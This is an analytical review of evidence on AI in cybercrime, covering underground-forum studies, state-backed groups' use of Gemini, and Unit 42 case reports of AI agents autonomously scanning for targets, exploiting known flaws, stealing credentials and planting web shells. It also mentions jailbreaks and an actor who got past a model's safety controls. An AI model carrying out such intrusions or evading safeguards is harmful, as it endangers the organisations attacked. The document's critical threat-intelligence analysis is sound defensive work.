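Unit 42 claimed in the 2026 report that AI was reducing the skill needed to write persuasive messages and working code. It attributed this to models built for criminals and to jailbreaks, which get an ordinary model to ignore its safety rules. The drunk extortionist and the insider fit the claim, but two cases don't establish a trend. Underground forums provide broader evidence because would-be criminals discuss their tools there, including the ones that didn't work.

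Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 relevant threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. People who could already program found the tools useful, mostly for ordinary tasks such as checking errors, but they still needed to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes.

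Forum users showed plenty of interest in models sold for crime but offered little evidence that the models worked well. The apparent developers of one such model admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Mainstream models could still help criminals, but Hughes and colleagues found that, after late 2024, jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within days or a week.

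The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise, and several people who had finished a project with AI couldn't make money from it.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. The researchers searched about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 0.30% matched, and 62% of the matches came from a single community about hacking. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but the communities on bank fraud and money laundering had only eight matches between them. The researchers concluded that their results only partly supported the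 idea that AI lowers barriers to crime.

This only measures what people discuss, though. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email doesn't need to mention it on a forum, and people may stop mentioning a term once it becomes routine. Sundriyal and colleagues couldn't rule out that fraudsters don't discuss their methods in semi-public places.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit. The open forums they studied don't cover invitation-only groups or the larger criminal organisations, which are more likely to attack Unit 42's clients. They learned little from the forums about the use of AI in corporate fraud, which they thought was probably confined to more professional operations. But they argued that if AI had given beginners a real advantage, people would be selling tools and guides based on it, and they found little sign of such a market. They also warned that security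 companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

The forum evidence conflicts with Unit 42's claim about code more than its claim about messages. The extortionist needed a threatening letter, and language models write letters well. Hughes and colleagues themselves found that AI had made more difference to fraudulent emails, conversations and images than to hacking. The insider is a better example of AI helping with technical work, but already had access to the company's systems and its AI assistant.

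Both sets of forum data also end before the autumn of 2026. In October Unit 42 published a case report on a threat actor who had used AI to help plan and carry out several kinds of cybercrime, so the forum data may understate what attackers can now do with AI.

### What Google can see of state-backed groups

Unit 42 had only limited evidence of large-scale AI use by state-backed groups, but incident responders can see little of that work. Google can see what such groups ask Gemini because it runs the model. On 12 February 2026, five days before Unit 42's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed attackers, who used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the person's attention. UNC2970,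 a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, researched defence companies, technical jobs and salaries. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, partly to fix its code.

Google also connected some of this activity to real attacks. UNC6418, a group Google hasn't tied to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is much better evidence than the style of a message because it links a request to a model with a later attack.

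Google also has an incomplete view, because it can't see what attackers ask other companies' models or models they run on their own computers. It didn't measure how much time Gemini saved attackers or whether their phishing worked. It had not seen state-backed groups achieve any "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

The two companies' findings are compatible. State-backed groups were probably using AI mainly for research, writing and help with code, and far more than Unit 42 could see from its clients' networks.

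## Intrusions run by AI agents

Between July and November 2026, Unit 42 published case reports on attacks in which AI agents ran commands themselves. In some cases, Unit 42 had an agent's logs or working files, which are better evidence than the style of a message or script. Three of the reports show how attackers divided the work between themselves and their agents.

| Report | What people did | What agents did |
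|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Set the first task, and carried out separate attacks by hand | Chose targets, found attack code and tried to break in |
| 2 September | Set objectives and made the main decisions | Mapped the network, searched for passwords, tested access to other systems and wrote a report |
| 24 November | Got initial access and chose what to go after | Explored systems, stole credentials and moved between machines |

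### The agent that exposed its operator's server

The July report is about a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent instructions to an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent combined Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In response to one instruction, it started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed its contents to the internet. Unit 42 could then read the attacker's scripts, target lists, configuration files and logs of the agent's actions.

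One log covers a session on 7 May 2026. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent worked through these steps:

1. It picked a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and downloaded public code for exploiting it. Using a search engine for internet-connected systems, it found 84 installations. It identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because the target lacked settings that the exploit relied on.
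2. It gave up on Langflow as a low-value target, checked how widely people used 10 families of products, and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular attack code.
3. It settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because the attack code had 258 stars (GitHub's version of likes). The search engine listed 647,017 installations, of which 25,209 were in China.
4. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese addresses and checked about 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack also needed a form that was open to the public, and the agent found none. It then scanned more than 50 other systems, again without finding one, and the log ends there.

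The agent chose its own targets and changed its plan after a failure, but no break-in by the agent was confirmed. All the confirmed harm came from attacks that the operator carried out by hand. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in a remote-access product, and ran commands on 11 systems that used a particular programming tool. The most persistent attack, against a government body in Malaysia, was also manual and lasted several days.

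Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous attacks. If the 14 confirmed successes were all separate targets, the attacks succeeded against about 3% of them. The true figure could be higher, because the attacker deleted one list of targets before the researchers got to it.

AI may also have helped with the manual attacks. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in folders for developing exploits, but recovered no chat logs. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

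Some of the report's conclusions go further than this evidence. Unit 42 wrote that the workflow confirmed a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", although the agent never gained initial access. It also claimed that the agent had done "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But the agent sampled only about 100 addresses, so even 200 hours of human work would mean two hours on each. Checking which version of a program a server runs takes seconds, and attackers automated such checks long before language models existed. The agent probably saved its operator some time deciding what to attack, but Unit 42 didn't measure how long a person would have taken.

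Unit 42 also called the margin of failure "narrow", because only ordinary settings on the targets stopped the attacks. This assessment is hard to judge, since none of the targets the agent tried was vulnerable. But the agent had tried only a tiny fraction of the 25,209 installations, and a longer run might have found a vulnerable one.

### The ten-hour intrusion

The agents in the September case got much further. According to Unit 42, the attacker got in through a service exposed to the internet and used an agent to map the company's internal systems. Other agents searched its code for passwords and access tokens that developers had left there. Those tokens opened the system where the company stored its other secrets, including administrator credentials. The attacker then stole keys to its cloud accounts and used the company's own AI services to continue the attack.

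The attacker used more than 50 techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and didn't need a previously unknown vulnerability. The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but controls on changes to that code blocked the attempt. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security.

Unit 42 first described this as part of a ransomware attack. On 3 September it corrected the report to say that the attack was an intrusion, not ransomware. The attacker did negotiate for a ransom, but the report doesn't mention any encrypted files. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out the correction three days later in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, on the German site KIberblick, when several news outlets still had "ransomware" in their headlines.

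#### Evidence that the attacker used AI

During the negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used frontier models and agent frameworks built for attacks. An extortionist has a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened victim may be more likely to pay. Cornelißen argued that the claim of AI use came from this statement rather than forensic work. He also noted that Unit 42 named no model or framework and didn't describe the statement as verified.

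The criticism of the statement is fair, but it isn't the only evidence. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* separates the attacker's claim from what the researchers found. Unit 42 listed three indicators that it had observed:

- **Model calls:** The attacker called several frontier AI agents in parallel.
- **Shared files:** Structured text files carried information between agents and from one session to the next.
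- **Custom scripts:** Unit 42 judged with high confidence that AI had written them, because of elements in their user interface.

The scripts are the weakest evidence that an AI agent ran the intrusion, because Unit 42 again inferred AI use from style, and a person can run a script that a model wrote. The files are better evidence because coding agents often keep notes in this form, although people do too. The model calls are the strongest evidence because they would show that models were used during the attack.

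Unit 42 doesn't say where it saw those calls. The victim's cloud AI services may have recorded some of them, but the attacker could use those services only after stealing the keys. So there is good evidence that AI took part in the intrusion, but it's less clear how much of the early work the agents did.

The report's opening says that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but a later caption specifies that the attacker "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions". Cornelißen took more detail from the accompanying diagram. The attacker judged which lines of attack had worked, returned to blocked tasks and maintained the information that all the agents shared. Five kinds of agent did reconnaissance, developed exploits, sorted stolen credentials, tested access to further systems and wrote documentation. The exploit agent used each failed request to decide what to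 try next.

#### How long people would have taken

Unit 42 estimated that the work would take several red teams (testers who attack an organisation with its permission) "around two weeks". According to CyberScoop, Rubin told reporters that it would have taken at least ten days before AI. These may be the same estimate, since two weeks contain ten working days.

Ten hours is a 24-fold gain if those ten days were full days, but only an eightfold gain if they were eight-hour working days. Neither Unit 42 nor Rubin explained how they had reached their figure. Red teams are also an odd comparison because, unlike criminals, they have to avoid disrupting their client's business.

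The ten hours also aren't comparable to the caseload's 72 minutes, because the ten hours cover the whole operation. Unit 42 gave no times for the individual steps, so outsiders can't tell when the first data left the network.

The attacker did a lot in ten hours. Agents tested several systems at once and helped the attacker set up overlapping ways to keep access, including through cloud identities, login keys and the company's software-building tools. One person would have had to do much of this in sequence, so it is plausible that AI saved the attacker a lot of time, although the two-week figure is only an estimate.

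### A command every 1.4 seconds

Unit 42's November report, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), describes campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of system. A news story about the findings, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. The targets included government bodies, manufacturers, schools or universities, and logistics companies.

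In every campaign, the attacker first placed a web shell on a vulnerable web application. A web shell is a malicious program on a web server that lets an intruder run commands remotely. The attacker then handed the intrusion over to an AI agent but still made the strategic choices, such as telling it to target the payment system.

Faisal gives several examples of agents adapting without waiting for a person. One agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges in turn. At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent failed to get cloud credentials by one method and succeeded with another. It surveyed 20 cloud services in eight regions, then targeted payment and financial data.

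Another agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server. It began placing web shells there within two minutes and put them in more than 40 locations over the next 26 minutes. The agent kept working after the change of operating system, which would have broken many scripts. This is more interesting than its speed, since an ordinary script could copy files to 40 places much faster.

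#### What the gap measures

The time between commands attracted the most attention. Faisal reported a median gap of 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over, which makes the agent about 17 times as fast. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* gives the same two medians. Its headline figure is correct for the rate of commands, since 17 times as fast is 1,600% faster, but not for whole attacks, as two of the campaigns show.

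| Commands | Time needed at 1.4 seconds each | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 19 minutes | 140 minutes of agent activity, over two days |
| More than 8,000 | Just over 3 hours | 12 days |

The Jerusalem Post wrote that 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 1.4 seconds. It's actually one every 10.5 seconds. At 1.4 seconds each, the agent would have run 6,000 commands in that time. (The 800 are unique commands, so the average gap was shorter if the agent repeated some of them.)

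The average can be so much longer than the median because the length of the longest gaps doesn't affect the median. Suppose that the 1.4-second median applied to this attack and the agent ran 800 commands. Half of the gaps would then have taken at most nine minutes in total, and the other half would have filled the remaining 131 minutes, averaging about 20 seconds each. An agent might spend that time waiting for a scan to finish, for the model to produce a plan or for a person to give new instructions.

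The 140 minutes exclude the time when the agent was inactive, and the attack was spread over two days. In the longer campaign, 8,000 commands would take about 53 hours at the human median, 50 hours more than at the agent's median, which is 17 times as fast. If nothing else had changed, the campaign would have lasted about 14 days instead of 12, so we roughly estimate that the faster commands shortened it by about 15%.

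This is only an illustration, because a person might need far fewer commands to reach the same goal, or much longer to read the results and decide what to do. Agents could save more time on that thinking than on typing. A fair test would compare how long people and agents take to reach the same goal on similar networks, rather than rely on the gap between commands.

The comparison may also be partly circular. Faisal describes speed as the first sign that an agent was at work. If Unit 42 used speed to decide which commands came from an agent, some of the difference between the medians would follow from how it sorted them. Other signs make this less of a concern. In every campaign the agents organised their commands under section headings, and in more than half they left step-by-step notes on their reasoning in the scripts, which people rarely do during a break-in. But Unit 42 could easily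 have missed agents that left no such notes.

### Espionage, fraud and the Cairn framework

Three reports from the autumn add evidence of other kinds of attack. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who used custom malware and web shells against government systems and stole credentials. In February, Unit 42 had found only limited evidence of large-scale AI use by state-backed groups. Spying on a government is consistent with a state-backed group, but the choice of target doesn't prove who was responsible.

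Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (21 October 2026) describes a single threat actor who got past a model's safety controls. This person used AI to coordinate credential theft, plan fraud over internet phone services and steal databases. Unit 42 tagged the report with DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, the same combination as in the July case. The same AI tools may help a criminal commit several kinds of crime.

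Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (12 November 2026) makes the strongest claim about results. According to its summary, attackers used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to "autonomously breach" targets in these sectors. In the July case, by contrast, the agent had found and attacked targets but failed to get in. "Autonomously" may not mean without human direction, since Unit 42 also used the word for the ten-hour intrusion, where a person made the main decisions.

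### How new the methods are

eSecurity Planet wrote that the methods in the ten-hour intrusion weren't especially new. The major change was how quickly the agents could carry them out, assess the results and decide what to do next.

That fits Unit 42's other cases, in which agents mostly used known flaws and public code. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) similarly concluded that AI-enabled threats had become more visible in the first half of the year, but that most of the activity added to existing methods rather than replacing them.

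Dekel and Fakterman told The Jerusalem Post that "the only effective defense" was AI-based security that detects breaches as quickly as the intruder moves. Palo Alto Networks sells such systems. Unit 42's own cases suggest that ordinary precautions can work too. In July, login requirements and default settings kept the agent out. In September, a rule about who could change the company's code stopped the attacker from planting backdoors, but it protected only one part of the network, and by then the attacker had administrator credentials.
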